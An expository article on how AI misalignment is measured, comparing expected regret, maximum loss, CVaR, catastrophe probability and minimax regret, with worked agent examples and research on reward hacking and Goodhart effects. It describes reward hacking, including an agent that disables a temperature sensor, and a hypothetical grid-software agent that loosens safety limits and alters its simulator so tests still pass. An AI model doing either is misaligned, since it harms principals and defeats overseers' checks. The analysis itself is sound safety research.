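# Expected, worst-case and tail-sensitive measures of AI misalignment

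## From a misaligned agent to a distribution of losses

An AI system is misaligned when what it does departs from what the people it works for want. These departures range from trivial to ruinous, so comparing two imperfect systems requires a way to measure how misaligned each one is. The usual way is to express the harm to those people as a number. There are several ways to calculate this number, and which system comes out safer can depend on the one used.

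Suppose a company must choose between two AI agents to run its warehouses. The first falls slightly short every day, shipping a few orders late and letting a little stock spoil. The second does better on almost every day, but very rarely does something the company cannot recover from. The second agent may have the better average even after counting the disaster, though its worst day is far worse. Two managers could agree on every fact about both agents and still choose differently, because one looks at averages and the other at worst days.

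The comparison is mainly among four measures. Expected regret is the average shortfall from the best achievable result. Maximum loss is the largest possible shortfall. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average shortfall across the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Catastrophe probability is the chance that the shortfall reaches a level the people concerned regard as catastrophic.

### Principal, policy and loss

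In economics, a principal delegates authority to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) places AI alignment within this older framework, in which the agent's actions may fail to reflect the principal's interests. With machines, this often happens because nobody has managed to write those interests down in full. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a human who gives an AI agent an incomplete stand-in for her utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. They derived the conditions under which optimising the stand-in lowers her utility by an arbitrarily large amount, even though the agent succeeds by its own objective.

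The principal ultimately cares about the agent's actions, as *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out, though people tend to describe alignment as agreement between goals. We should therefore measure the agent's policy, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each action the agent might take next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize this in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The world moves through a sequence of states, and a reward function *r* scores each state according to the principal's preferences. The return of a run is *r*(s₁) + γ*r*(s₂) + γ²*r*(s₃) + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. A policy's value is its expected return. The best-case value is the value of the best policy available to someone who knew how the world works and what the principal wants.

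Write V* for that best-case value and U for the utility the principal gets from one run. The loss of the run is then L = V* − U, and the average of L over all the runs a policy might produce is the policy's expected regret. (In a random environment a lucky run can beat V*, which makes its loss negative. The examples below leave luck of that sort out.)

Loss in this sense combines the effects of bad values and bad judgement. An agent that wants exactly what the principal wants can still cause a large loss if it forecasts badly. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat values and judgement separately, along with the range of actions open to the agent. They show that a principal can be right to delegate to an agent with somewhat different values if it is accurate enough, as with a financial adviser who charges fees the client would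 rather not pay. Combining the two does no harm when deciding whether to deploy an agent, since the loss is the same size whichever caused it, but it makes it harder to tell what to repair.

Marklund and colleagues object instead that an agent can fall far short of the best without doing harm. An agent that achieves half of what an ideal agent could achieve may have an enormous loss and still leave the principal much better off than having no agent would. They therefore propose other reference points, which bear on where to draw the line for a catastrophe. Moving the reference point by a fixed amount shifts every agent's average loss equally, so it can't change which agent has the smaller average, but it can change whether the principal should want either agent.

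### One curve, many possible numbers

The same policy can produce a different loss each time it runs, so the principal faces a distribution of possible losses, each with a probability. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) defines a risk metric as any rule that turns such a random cost into a single real number. It illustrates the two extremes, average cost and worst-case cost, with a self-driving car. Few passengers would be reassured to hear that the car does not crash on average, but a car that considered only the worst case, with the aim of never crashing, would never drive.

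Some risk analysts would rather not reduce the distribution to a single number. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), writing with nuclear plants in mind in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. They objected that multiplying probability by consequence equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, uses the expected value as its main definition but acknowledges that it does not show whether the risk comes from many small losses or from a few large and improbable ones. Kaplan and Garrick suggested that decision-makers could look at the curves for two designs and ask whether the safer one is worth its extra price. That is sensible advice for a board choosing between two reactors, but someone who has to rank hundreds of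 candidate policies automatically, or write a release rule with a threshold, needs a single number.

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, gives a worked case of what an average can miss. Two policies each operate for 20 steps in an environment that starts out normal and has a 2% chance at every step of turning adverse for good. In normal conditions the aggressive policy earns 1.2 per step and the cautious one 1.0. In adverse conditions both lose 2 per step, and the aggressive policy also pays a one-off penalty of 10 when conditions turn. Duffey simulated 200,000 runs of each. Average utility came out at 8.75 for the aggressive policy and 8.87 for the cautious one, which is nearly a tie. But the aggressive policy finished at −40 or lower in 7.8% of its runs, against 2.0% for the cautious policy, and the average loss over its worst 5% of runs was 47.4 against 37.6. (Duffey takes loss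 to be simply the negative of utility.)

This case is easier than it looks because the cautious policy does better on all three figures, so there is no need to choose between them. The adverse regime is also not especially rare, since with a 2% chance per step, about a third of all runs enter it before they end. Comparisons are harder when one agent does better on average and another does better in the tail, meaning the worst outcomes of the distribution.

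### Where the chance comes from

An agent whose loss is 0 with probability 99% and 500 with probability 1% has an expected loss of 5. The 1% could have at least four origins, and its meaning is different for each.

The first source of chance is the environment, such as users, markets, weather and adversaries. All the chance in Duffey's simulation comes from this source. Here "1%" means that the agent handles one in a hundred of the situations it will meet badly. This figure depends on where the agent is deployed as much as on the agent itself, so it changes when the agent moves to different users. Situations may also be shared between copies of the agent. If the bad 1% is a market crash, every copy meets it at once.

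The agent's own randomness is another source of variation. A language model samples its output, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) separates this randomness from the variation among requests by defining a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled output to that query shows the behaviour in question. An average elicitation probability of 1% could mean that every query fails 1% of the time, or that 1% of queries always fail and the rest never do. In both cases, sending 100 different random queries has about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. Sending a single random query 100 times also has about a 63% chance in the first case, but only a 1% chance in the second. A developer can deal with the second agent by finding and blocking the bad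 queries, but this doesn't work for the first agent, because any query can fail.

Uncertainty about the principal's values is different again, because it affects every run in the same way. Marklund and colleagues call it specification uncertainty. They assume that the designer could write down her preferences exactly if she had enough time, but she hasn't had the time, so she is unsure which specification is right. For example, an agent might save money by draining a pond when the designer is 99% sure that nobody cares about the pond. The agent drains it in every run, so the loss is either zero in every run or 500 in every run. Watching a thousand more runs would not change the 1% probability that somebody cares, but talking to the neighbours might settle the question.

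The last source of uncertainty is which agent training has produced. Training involves chance, so the same recipe can produce different models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested this directly by repeating one training recipe and changing only the random seed, which sets part of the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Scores varied between training runs by roughly twice the sampling error that people normally quote. These were accuracy scores, so they are little evidence of how much misalignment varies between runs, but they do show that scores for a recipe have a different distribution from scores for a single trained model. Marklund and colleagues account for this by treating the agent's policy as random, and they note that their performance figure therefore describes the design process rather than the particular agent it produced. Duffey takes the policy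 as given when listing uncertainties.

A 1% of this last kind is the hardest to pin down. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a designer who cannot tell whether an AI is aligned. On one reading of its model, the designer weights the worst-case payoff by α, the probability that the AI is misaligned, and the best-case payoff by 1 − α. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), computing a probability of catastrophe would require a prior distribution over the value functions that training might have instilled. The natural candidate is a prior that favours simple functions, and there is some evidence that machine learning favours them too. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to write it down, and by choosing the language one can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes. Two careful people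 could therefore start from the same evidence and the same preference for simplicity and report very different values of α.

Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. When a frequency is unknown, they put a probability distribution over its possible values. An agent whose own sampling makes it fail one time in a hundred has a known failure frequency of 1%. If training has made an agent either harmless or thoroughly bad, its failure frequency is either 0 or 100%, and a 1% chance of failure is the observer's degree of belief that the agent is bad.

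For a single run, the distribution of losses is the same in both cases, with an expected loss of 5. Over 1,000 runs, the expected total is 5,000 in both cases, but the distributions differ. If the runs fail independently, about 10 of them fail, the total loss is near 5,000, and the chance that it reaches 100,000, which would take 200 failures, is negligible. If the uncertainty is instead about which agent training has produced, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance that every run fails, for a total loss of 500,000. A principal who can absorb a loss of 5,000 but would be ruined by one of 100,000 therefore faces a 1% chance of ruin in the second case and almost none in the first.

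Merging all the sources into a single distribution is legitimate. In the framework of Herrmann and colleagues, a "state" specifies both how the world is and what the agent believes and wants, and the principal assigns probabilities to such states. The merged distribution gives the correct average, but a distribution for one run does not show which losses occur together across runs. Calculating the probability of a catastrophe therefore also requires specifying the number of runs and how they depend on one another.

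### Agents A, B and C

Three example agents, with losses given per run, show how the measures differ. Agent A always loses 10. Agent B usually loses 1 but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000. Agent C, used in the earlier calculations, has a 99% chance of losing 0 and a 1% chance of losing 500. A and B are the two warehouse agents, now with numbers. C falls between them, with failures that are far more common than B's but far milder. The example assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, which is never true of a real system.

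In the example, the tail fraction β, the share of worst outcomes that a tail measure covers, is 1%. The catastrophe threshold *c*, the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe, is 100,000. The table also includes value at risk (VaR), from which CVaR takes its name. Majumdar and Pavone define VaR as the smallest number *z* for which the probability of a loss greater than *z* is at most β.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Order, smallest figure first |
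|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 2 | 5 | B, C, A |
| Maximum loss | 10 | 1,000,000 | 500 | A, C, B |
| VaR, worst 1% | 10 | 1 | 0 | C, B, A |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 101 | 500 | A, B, C |
| Catastrophe probability | 0 | one in a million | 0 | A and C tied, then B |

(The 2 and the 101 are rounded.) No two measures give the same ranking. Maximum loss and catastrophe probability come closest, since both put B last, but A and C tie on catastrophe probability. Each agent comes first, or ties for first, on at least one measure and last on at least one other. If we compared only A and B, the measures would fall into two groups, with expected loss and VaR ranking B first and the other three ranking A first. With C included, the measures within each group also disagree.

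The five measures rank the agents differently because each depends on a different part of the curves that Kaplan and Garrick wanted people to look at, and these curves cross. The chance of losing more than 5 is 100% for A, 1% for C and one in a million for B, so B looks best at that level. The chance of losing more than 100 is zero for A, so A looks best there and C looks worst. Only B can lose more than 1,000. If one agent's curve were at or below another's at every level of loss, all five measures would rank it at least as safe as the other.

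## Expected regret

Since the loss of a run is L = V* − U, a policy's expected regret equals V* minus the policy's value. Agents A, B and C have expected regrets of 10, 2 and 5 per run.

Those figures have no natural unit. If we multiply every reward by ten, the principal's preferences stay as they were, but all three regrets grow tenfold. Researchers therefore often divide the regret by the gap between the best policy and the worst:

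normalised regret = (V* − V) / (V* − V₋)

Here V is the value of the policy being scored and V₋ is the value of the worst available policy. The best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1, whatever unit value is measured in. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) measures regret against this range to study how much a principal can lose if an agent optimises one reward function instead of another.

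Dividing by the range can make harmful agents look good when the worst policy is extremely bad. Suppose the worst warehouse policy loses 1,000,000 in every run. Agent A's normalised regret is then 0.00001, C's is 0.000005 and B's is 0.000002, so all three look almost perfect. Marklund and colleagues point out that the worst policy is the one a capable agent would follow if it set out to hurt the principal, whereas most of the worry about misaligned AI is about harm done as a by-product. People who cut down a rainforest do not mean to hurt the animals in it, and the animals would fare much worse if they did. So an agent could destroy everything the principal has and still have a low normalised regret. Say the best policy is worth 100, having no agent is worth 60, and the worst policy is worth −900. Having no agent then gives a normalised regret of 0.04, and an agent that leaves the principal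 with 0 has a normalised regret of only 0.1.

### What averages are good for

Expected losses add, so the expected loss over 1,000 runs is 1,000 times that of one run, whether or not the runs fail together. An agent that loses 1 on average in routine jobs and 20 in difficult ones has an expected loss of 2.9 if a tenth of its jobs are difficult. If the share of difficult jobs changes, we can recompute the figure without testing again. Tail measures don't combine this way. Adding the average loss over the worst 1% of days at one warehouse to the same figure for another generally overstates the figure for both together, because their bad days may fall on different dates.

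An average is also easy to estimate. The mean loss over a set of test runs is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and quadrupling the number of runs halves its typical error if the losses have finite variance.

Theorists like averages for a related reason. A policy's value is an average of a sum of rewards, so a small error in the rewards causes a small error in the value, which theorists can trace with ordinary algebra. Most results about misspecified objectives depend on this property.

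### What the average hides in agent B

Agent B's usual loss of 1 and its one-in-a-million loss of 1,000,000 each contribute about 1 to its expected loss of 2. (The average does count the catastrophe, then, and some decision theorists hold that it gives it exactly the weight it deserves.)

A tester who runs B 10,000 times has a 99% chance of never seeing the rare event. Every loss in the sample is then 1, so the estimate is 1, and the usual margin of error, calculated from the spread of the results, is zero. In most of the remaining cases the event occurs once and the estimate jumps to about 101. The estimate is unbiased because these possibilities average out to 2, but no tester ever gets an estimate close to 2. The true standard deviation of B's loss is about 1,000, so the true standard error after 10,000 runs is about 10, five times the mean the tester is trying to estimate.

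Further testing would eventually find the event, though it would take millions of runs, and a scoring scale that stops too early would still understate the loss. Suppose graders score the loss in each run from 0 to 100 and record anything worse as 100. B's expected loss falls from 2 to 1.0001. C's falls from 5 to 1, because its rare losses of 500 now count as 100, and A's stays at 10. C now ranks slightly ahead of B, and the million-unit loss that made up half of B's average contributes only 0.0001.

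Clipping does more damage if the developer also trains on the clipped scale. An agent that minimises the clipped loss would accept B's one-in-a-million gamble for any saving above about 0.0001 per run, although the gamble gives the principal an expected loss of 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) make the same point in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account if its developers squeeze profits and losses into a bounded interval. Clipping is sometimes harmless, as when researchers train agents on Atari games and clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, because the score is only a stand-in for what they want. But financial returns do have extreme values, so a clipped scale is a misspecified objective for them.

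### Why an accurate reward can produce a bad policy

For most tasks, nobody can write down the reward function, so developers train a reward model on examples of human judgement, check it on held-back examples, and then optimise an agent against it. They care about the agent's regret, but they can measure only the reward model's average error on the held-back examples. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low worst-case regret. It also proves that for any fixed average error, however small, the regret can still be large under some realistic data distributions.

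Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most ε in every state. With discount factor γ, the value it assigns to any policy is then wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The optimised agent follows the policy with the highest learned value. At worst, that policy's learned value is too high by ε/(1 − γ) and the best policy's is too low by the same amount, so the agent's regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the regret cannot exceed 0.2. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives regret bounds along these lines.

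Held-back examples give only an average error, but the argument requires a limit on the error in every state. If the data cover every state, with each making up at least a share *p* of the data, a mistake of size *e* in any one state adds at least *p* × *e* to the average error. So if the average error is δ, no single mistake can be larger than δ/*p*, and the regret is at most 2δ/(*p*(1 − γ)). For given data, a low enough δ makes this bound as small as one likes, which is the first half of the result.

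The data can also vary while δ stays fixed. Suppose one warehouse record in 100,000 shows someone disabling a temperature sensor. The true reward for this is −1, but the reward model gives it +1. The model is correct everywhere else, where rewards never exceed 0.9. Its average error is only 0.00002, yet an agent optimised against it disables the sensor at every opportunity. Even if the developer requires a smaller average error, a data set in which the act is rarer will meet that requirement without correcting the mistake.

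The agent causes the damage by changing how often the mistake matters. Skalse and colleagues had already objected to test-set accuracy for this reason, since it holds only for the distribution that supplied the test set and optimisation necessarily moves away from that distribution. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as this shift of probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that this can happen even in a simple environment, using a two-point example in which the reward looks predictive during training but optimising it lowers the rate at which people would really accept the output.

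Skalse and colleagues suggest comparing the reward functions directly. Their distance is zero whenever two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on the normalised regret. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments (32 states, 4 actions), a distance of this type had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier distances. Computing it requires the true reward function, so it is mainly a tool for evaluating reward learning methods on problems where that function is known.

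In these theorems, "worst-case regret" means the highest expected regret among the policies that optimisation might produce. Each policy's regret is still an average over its runs, so agent B would satisfy a guarantee that worst-case regret is at most 2.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the penalty for departing

Optimisation moves an agent away from the data, so developers commonly penalise the agent for how far it moves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, the model earns its learned reward minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its own behaviour and that of a reference model. For distributions P and Q, this divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs x. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as P favours outputs that are rare under Q. Developers hope that the reward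 model is accurate enough for behaviour close to the reference model's. Fluri and colleagues showed that, even with penalties of this kind, a reward model with low error can still lead to high regret.

Kwa and colleagues had found one mechanism a year earlier. They modeled the learned reward as true utility plus an error and studied the case where the error is heavy-tailed. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than e^(−*tx*) for every *t* > 0. They proved that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

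Suppose the chance that an output of the reference model scores above *x* is 1/*x*³. A policy can raise the average score by at least 10 by producing outputs that score above 1,000 in 1% of its runs and otherwise behaving like the reference model. The divergence is then about 0.15 (using natural logarithms). The policy can achieve the same gain with outputs that score above 1,000,000 in one run out of 100,000, and the divergence is then only about 0.0003. It keeps shrinking as the policy gets the same gain from rarer, higher scores. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding *x* is e^(−*x*), the divergence is about 10 in both cases, so the penalty works.

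"Catastrophic Goodhart" is the name that Kwa and colleagues gave to this outcome, after Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its worth once people aim at it. The catastrophe in the name is milder than the ones that concern us here. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference model also has almost the same average utility, so the training has merely achieved nothing. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including the loss. If the reference model's losses are heavy-tailed, there are policies that the penalty can barely distinguish from it and whose expected loss is as large as one likes. Agent B gives a sense of the scale. Take a reference model that loses 1,000,000 in one run out of a billion and 1 in all the others. B's divergence from it is only about 0.000006, yet B's expected loss is twice as large. (If the reference model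 could never lose 1,000,000, the divergence would be infinite and the penalty would rule B out.)

The evidence from 2024 on whether real reward models have such tails was mostly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one they found in 1% of its runs would have diverged by 13.35 and gained less than 0.03 in reward. Both models were small even for 2024, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

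Light tails aren't sufficient for safety, though. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that true utility grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided the error is both light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the error is independent. They think dependence explains why heavy optimisation lowered true performance in earlier experiments, even though the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. In their example, a reward model is right on average at every level of true utility but makes errors only on mediocre outputs, those with a utility between −1 and 1. The errors spread more widely than utility itself, so the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre outputs that the model has overrated. Average utility never exceeds 1, however strictly one selects on the score.

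*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for several families of distributions in which the effect of optimisation depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. Optimisation helps when the goal's tail is heavier, but as the error's tail becomes the heavier one, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They found that dependence does not change the kind of effect when both tails are light, and gave an example of over-optimisation with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error.

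Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises outputs that the reference model hardly ever produces. In the example with the 1/*x*³ tail, the order-2 version of this divergence is about 11.5 for the first manoeuvre and 18.4 for the second, so the penalty is now larger for the manoeuvre that reaches further out. For a class of heavy tails somewhat lighter than this one, they prove that a fixed limit on the divergence keeps the average learned reward finite. This result doesn't guarantee anything about true utility, though in their experiments the learned reward also agreed better with a more trustworthy "gold" reward than it did under the KL penalty.

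### When catastrophe is the expected result

The average doesn't reveal Agent B's disaster because the disaster is rare. If disaster is the usual outcome, the average is low, and no tail measure is needed to detect the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that disaster is the usual outcome to expect from a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes.

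They compare two ways of acting in ignorance. The first is to pick a policy without knowing the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but benign. They call the best average result from this approach the "contemporary value". The second is to take an agent that knows the environment completely and give it a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. The agent may then rearrange the world into something no person would recognise. They call the best average result here the "primordial value", and in the cases they have in mind it is close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They set a safety threshold between the two values and call an average result below it catastrophic.

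Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that an objective must contain if the agent's average performance is to reach the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/*a*) × *d*

The attainability *a* is the chance that an agent which knows the environment can bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over possible environments. The factor *d* is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the second lands heads with a probability equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of performance around it. If safe outcomes are very rare, *d* is large.

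The theorem has several conditions:

- The objective depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment.
- The agent knows the environment and picks the policy that maximises the objective.
- True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and are independent from one outcome to the next.
- Which results are attainable tells one nothing about which are desirable.

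A simplified version of their model shows where the two factors come from. Outcomes are either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and one in 1,000 is safe. Each outcome is assigned at random to one of a million bins. The environment opens one bin, which makes only its outcomes attainable, and the agent brings about the one its objective ranks highest. If the objective contains no information about the designer's preferences, that outcome is safe one time in 1,000. Since the designer doesn't know which bin will open, she has to put information about all of them into the objective. To make the agent safe half the time, she needs about 4 bits per bin, or 4 million bits in total. If a policy picked blindly is safe 90% of the time, its expected regret is 0.1, while the capable agent with the uninformed objective has an expected regret of 0.999.

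Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the theorem is alarming only if the real numbers are enormously larger. Marklund and colleagues think they are. Their example is a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid, where an outcome is the whole future stream of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of them because any particular one will probably be unattainable. But the factor *d* grows only with the logarithm of the rarity of safe outcomes. With a threshold of 0.5, it reaches one terabyte only if the second coin's chance of heads is about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That may be right for raw streams of data, since almost all of them are noise, but a learner could also rule out noise as a class.

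This makes independence between outcomes the most doubtful condition. A person who objects to one blackout objects to the next, and a reward model can learn this from a few examples. The researchers acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups, with rewards that are identical within each group and independent between groups. Attainability is then defined for each group instead of each outcome. They argue that it need not be any higher for a group than for a single outcome, assuming that the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. But a group as broad as "the lights stay on" contains a great many futures, and a capable agent could almost always reach one of them. If a single group has an attainability near 1, the factor 1/*a* is also near 1, and the bound no longer includes a factor of millions or billions. The bound therefore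 depends heavily on whether human preferences divide the future into a few broad regions or countless small ones.

The condition that attainable results give no information about desirable ones is also hard to reconcile with *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. In that paper, Marklund and colleagues stress that the present state of the world carries information about human preferences, because people have shaped it to suit themselves and evolved to want what it contains, such as oxygen. A designer could use this information by choosing an objective that rewards futures resembling the present, and such an objective might take far fewer bits to write down.

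A low average also does not always mean that a typical run is catastrophic. In the simplified model, the average is the probability of a safe outcome, so an average below one half means that most runs are unsafe. But when rewards can be anywhere between −1 and 1, an agent that earns 0.9 in half its runs and −0.8 in the other half has the same average as one that always earns 0.05. Marklund and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that nearly all outcomes are worth close to zero. The limits on reward also exclude agent B, since an event with a probability of one in a million can change the average by at most 0.000002. Their argument therefore does not justify relying on the average when losses can be vastly larger than usual.

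Developers also might not see the problem in their own figures. The coding agent's objective counts power cuts and requires the software to pass simulated tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its performance improves as measured by this proxy objective. Expected regret exposes the failure only if someone measures it in the principal's utility.

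The expected regret also has to be that of the agent the developer will deploy. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information about preferences, however small, some objective containing no more than that amount does better than the contemporary value if the optimisation is weak enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof shows only that a small amount of optimisation helps, and gives no way to find the point at which more begins to hurt. A developer who sees the average rising at one level of capability therefore can't tell whether the next level will be safe. Many current systems also stop learning before deployment and don't explicitly maximise anything afterwards, and the researchers leave open whether such systems behave like the agent in the theorem.

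## Maximum loss and minimax regret

An expected regret is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. A principal who doesn't trust hers can leave them out and ask how badly an agent could do. There are three common ways to answer, and people often confuse them:

- Maximum loss is the largest loss that a single run of the policy can produce.
- Maximum expected regret is the policy's expected regret in whichever environment makes that figure largest. The environments may differ in how the world works or in what the principal values.
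- Lowest utility is what the principal can expect in the environment where the policy serves her worst, whatever another policy could have achieved there.

Lowest utility gives the maximin rule, which picks the policy whose lowest utility is highest. Abraham Wald proposed it in the 1940s for statisticians who had no probabilities to put on the possible states of the world. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, he adapted it from John von Neumann's game theory, with nature as the opponent. Maximum expected regret gives the minimax regret rule, which picks the policy whose maximum expected regret is smallest. Leonard Savage suggested this rule in 1951 in a review of Wald's book, as *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) recounts. (Wald wrote his own rule as minimising the maximum loss, which adds to the confusion.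 His "loss" is a negative utility, not a shortfall from the best achievable result.)

### When maximin and minimax regret disagree

Suppose a warehouse agent can either spend the year building flood defences or trade as usual. The middle columns give the principal's utility.

| Policy | Ordinary year | Flood year | Lowest utility | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build defences | 30 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
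| Trade as usual | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Maximin picks building defences, because its worst payoff is 10, compared with 0 for trading as usual. Minimax regret picks trading as usual, because it falls only 10 short of the best available payoff in a flood year, while building defences falls 70 short in an ordinary year.

The flood year determines the maximin choice because both policies do badly in it, even though choosing one over the other makes little difference that year. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes the same effect when one scenario has a high but almost constant cost. In its simulations of random problems with two scenarios, the regret rule had the lower average cost. In a four-option example in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), maximin's first choice ranks last under minimax regret. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*,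 notes that the two rules agree when the best achievable utility is the same in every environment, because regret is then a constant minus utility.

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because it can ignore evidence. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments after seeing the results of a trial. In the worst state, both treatments fail every patient, so every way of using the results scores zero. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) points out that maximin therefore ranks all of them equally, including throwing the results away. Regret can only arise in states where one treatment is better, and in those states the trial helps the doctor choose. Manski reports that in balanced trials the minimax-regret rule comes close to choosing the treatment that did better. A developer who wants test results to affect which agent she deploys therefore has good reason to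 prefer minimax regret to maximin. However, *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* shows that minimax regret can also fail to separate the options if she cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as value at risk, instead of their average.

Adding an option can change how the minimax regret rule ranks the existing ones. Suppose the agent could also move the business onto barges, which would be worth 0 in an ordinary year and 95 in a flood year. The best achievable result in a flood year rises from 10 to 95. Maximum regret is now 85 for the defences, 95 for trading as usual and 100 for the barges. The rule therefore selects the defences instead of trading as usual, although neither has changed and the barges rank last. Herman Chernoff thought this a serious defect when he described it in 1954. Manski does not think it disqualifies the rule, because when the rule selects a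 single policy, no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If the rule were used to compare two AI agents, a third coming onto the market could reverse their order.

### Why language models share a maximum

A more basic problem with maximum loss over single runs is that it can fail to distinguish carefully trained language models from carelessly trained ones. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of picking a token is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. This probability is never zero, so the model has some chance of writing any text it has room for. If some text would cause a catastrophe, every model with the same vocabulary and enough room can produce it, so all these models have the same maximum loss.

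*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* uses a formula of the same form for an agent that optimises the world. The chance of each final state is proportional to its starting probability times e^(*k* × value), where value is the agent's rating of the state and *k* is the agent's optimising power. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach. People rate the four possible states 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one of them turns) and 0 (both turn and crash). One agent shares these ratings, while another agrees about the first three states but rates the crash at 1.

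With equal starting probabilities and *k* = 10, the formula gives a crash probability of about 0.01% for the agent with human values and about 70% for the other agent. Both have a maximum loss of 0.9. Increasing *k* lowers the first agent's crash probability and raises the second's, but their maximum losses stay equal at any finite *k*.

Developers can set small probabilities to exactly zero by sampling only from the most likely tokens, and then maximum loss can differ between models. But a disaster that remains possible still counts the same whether its probability is one in ten or barely high enough to avoid the cut-off.

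### Choosing the set of environments

The fix is to average over the agent's own randomness within each environment and take the maximum only across environments. The railway agent with human values then has an expected regret of about 0.03, and the other has about 0.64.

The result depends on which environments are on the list and how finely the list divides them. Suppose a rare combination of orders triggers agent B's disaster. If the list includes that combination as a separate environment, B's maximum expected regret is 1,000,000, and minimax regret selects agent A. If the list has a single entry for "the warehouse", which averages over all combinations of orders, B's maximum expected regret is 2, and minimax regret selects B. If the disaster instead comes from B's own sampling, B's expected regret is 2 in every environment, so the disaster won't show up however the environments are listed.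 Manski describes the set of possible states as subjective, since it contains whatever the decision-maker believes could occur.

Minimax regret ignores the probabilities of the possibilities on the list. In the example of the designer and her pond, draining it has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 500. Suppose that leaving it alone wastes 20 if nobody cares about it. The expected regret is 5 for draining and 19.8 for leaving it, so minimizing expected regret favours draining. The maximum regret is 500 for draining and 20 for leaving it, so minimax regret favours leaving it. This would hold even if she were 99.9999% sure that nobody cares, unless she removed the concerned neighbour from the list.

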